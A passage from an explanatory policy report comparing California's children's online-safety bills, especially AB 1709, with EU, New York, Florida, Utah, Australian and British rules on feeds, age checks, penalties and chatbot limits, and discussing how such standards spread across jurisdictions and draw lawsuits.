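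**The European Union** has no general minimum age for social media. Its Digital Services Act bans showing minors ads based on profiling and requires platforms to give minors a high level of privacy and safety. The largest platforms must offer every user a feed that does not rely on profiling, but users can keep the profiled one. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide revenue. In February 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that TikTok's autoplay, infinite scroll, notifications and personalized recommendations broke the act, so the EU may restrict these features without a law that names them.

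The EU's AI Act requires chatbot companies to make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI. It also bans AI systems that exploit a person's age in ways likely to cause significant harm. It does not limit how long children can use chatbots.

### Where California is stricter, equal or weaker

- **Age limit: about equal.** AB 1709 stops at 16, as Australia's law does. New York protects 16- and 17-year-olds as well, but so does SB 976.
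- **What the law bans: mixed.** California is stricter than New York, which does not ban autoplay outright. It is weaker than Australia and Florida, which ban some children's accounts altogether, and than Utah's blocked law on endless scrolling.
- **Parental consent: stricter.** Parents in New York can approve a personalized feed for a 14-year-old, but parents in California cannot.
- **Age checks: weaker than New York's.** California lets a platform rely on an age that someone typed into a phone. New York requires yearly tests of how often a method makes mistakes and how easily users can cheat it, and a typed birth date would be unlikely to pass. ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026) notes that the state sets standards for accuracy and privacy instead of choosing a technology.
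- **Who can sue: stricter, because of AB 2.** Families can't sue under AB 1709, whereas Florida's law lets a child recover up to $10,000. But a child whom a large platform negligently injures can recover three times her losses under AB 2. Utah also passed a law in 2024 that lets families sue over mental health harm from algorithmic feeds, with a minimum award of $10,000.
- **Maximum penalty: high for a US state.** Only Florida's maximum of $50,000 matches AB 1709's, and Florida counts violations instead of children. For 16- and 17-year-olds, California is less clear than New York, because SB 976 sets no fixed amount per violation, as Ungovr points out. Britain's limit of 10% of revenue would be about $20 billion for Meta, which AB 1709's maximum would reach only after knowing violations that affected about 400,000 children.
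- **Status: weaker for now.** Florida and Australia can already enforce their limits, while AB 1709 has yet to start.

New York also protects teenagers from exclusion better than California does. Platforms in New York may not deny minors access to content because they or their parents refuse consent, according to Crowell & Moring. California's AB 1709 lets a platform delete a 15-year-old's account instead of redesigning it.

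Newsom's claim is therefore most convincing for chatbots and for damages against social media companies, and least convincing for age checks.

### One design for the whole country

The lawmakers who wrote the bills hope to set standards for other states, the California Courts Newsroom reported. Those standards could spread without new laws elsewhere if companies find it cheaper to run one version of an app than several. In 2021, shortly before Britain began enforcing its code on children's data, YouTube turned autoplay off by default for users aged 13 to 17 worldwide.

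A platform that wanted one design for California and New York would need to follow the stricter rule on each point. It would give users under 16 no personalized feed or autoplay, require a parent's consent for a personalized feed for users aged 16 or 17, and use age checks accurate enough for New York. Closing young teenagers' accounts in both states would be risky because of New York's rule on access.

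When a feature earns them money, companies often change it only where the law requires. In 2023 TikTok and Meta gave users in the European Union the option of a feed that did not rely on profiling, as the Digital Services Act required, but did not offer it to Americans. Other companies withdraw from a state altogether, as the social network Bluesky did in August 2025 when it blocked access from Mississippi because it objected to the state's age-check law. Personalized feeds keep people watching advertisements, so platforms have a strong reason to limit the version required by AB 1709 to California. Time limits on chatbots might spread more easily, since an operator earns little from a child's third hour of free use.

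### Copying the text

California and other jurisdictions have copied parts of each other's laws. The definition of an addictive feed in SB 976, which AB 1709 repeats, closely follows New York's. California based its 2022 design code on Britain's, and Maryland, Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina then passed their own versions. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026) notes that South Carolina's law does not require impact assessments. Courts had already blocked that requirement in California's code. Oregon's and Washington's chatbot laws resemble SB 243 in requiring crisis protocols and reminders.

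States that pass similar laws tend to face similar lawsuits. New York passed a social media warning law similar to California's AB 56, and NetChoice sued over it on 13 November (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). A ruling against either state would make the next legislature considering such a law more cautious.

States can also follow Florida's model instead of California's. The Florida ruling weakens EPIC's argument that a feature ban is safer in court than an account ban, because Florida has now won on appeal with an account ban, while the Ninth Circuit has yet to decide whether California may restrict feeds. Legislators in Georgia and Alabama, which are in the same federal circuit as Florida, have more reason to copy Florida's law than California's.
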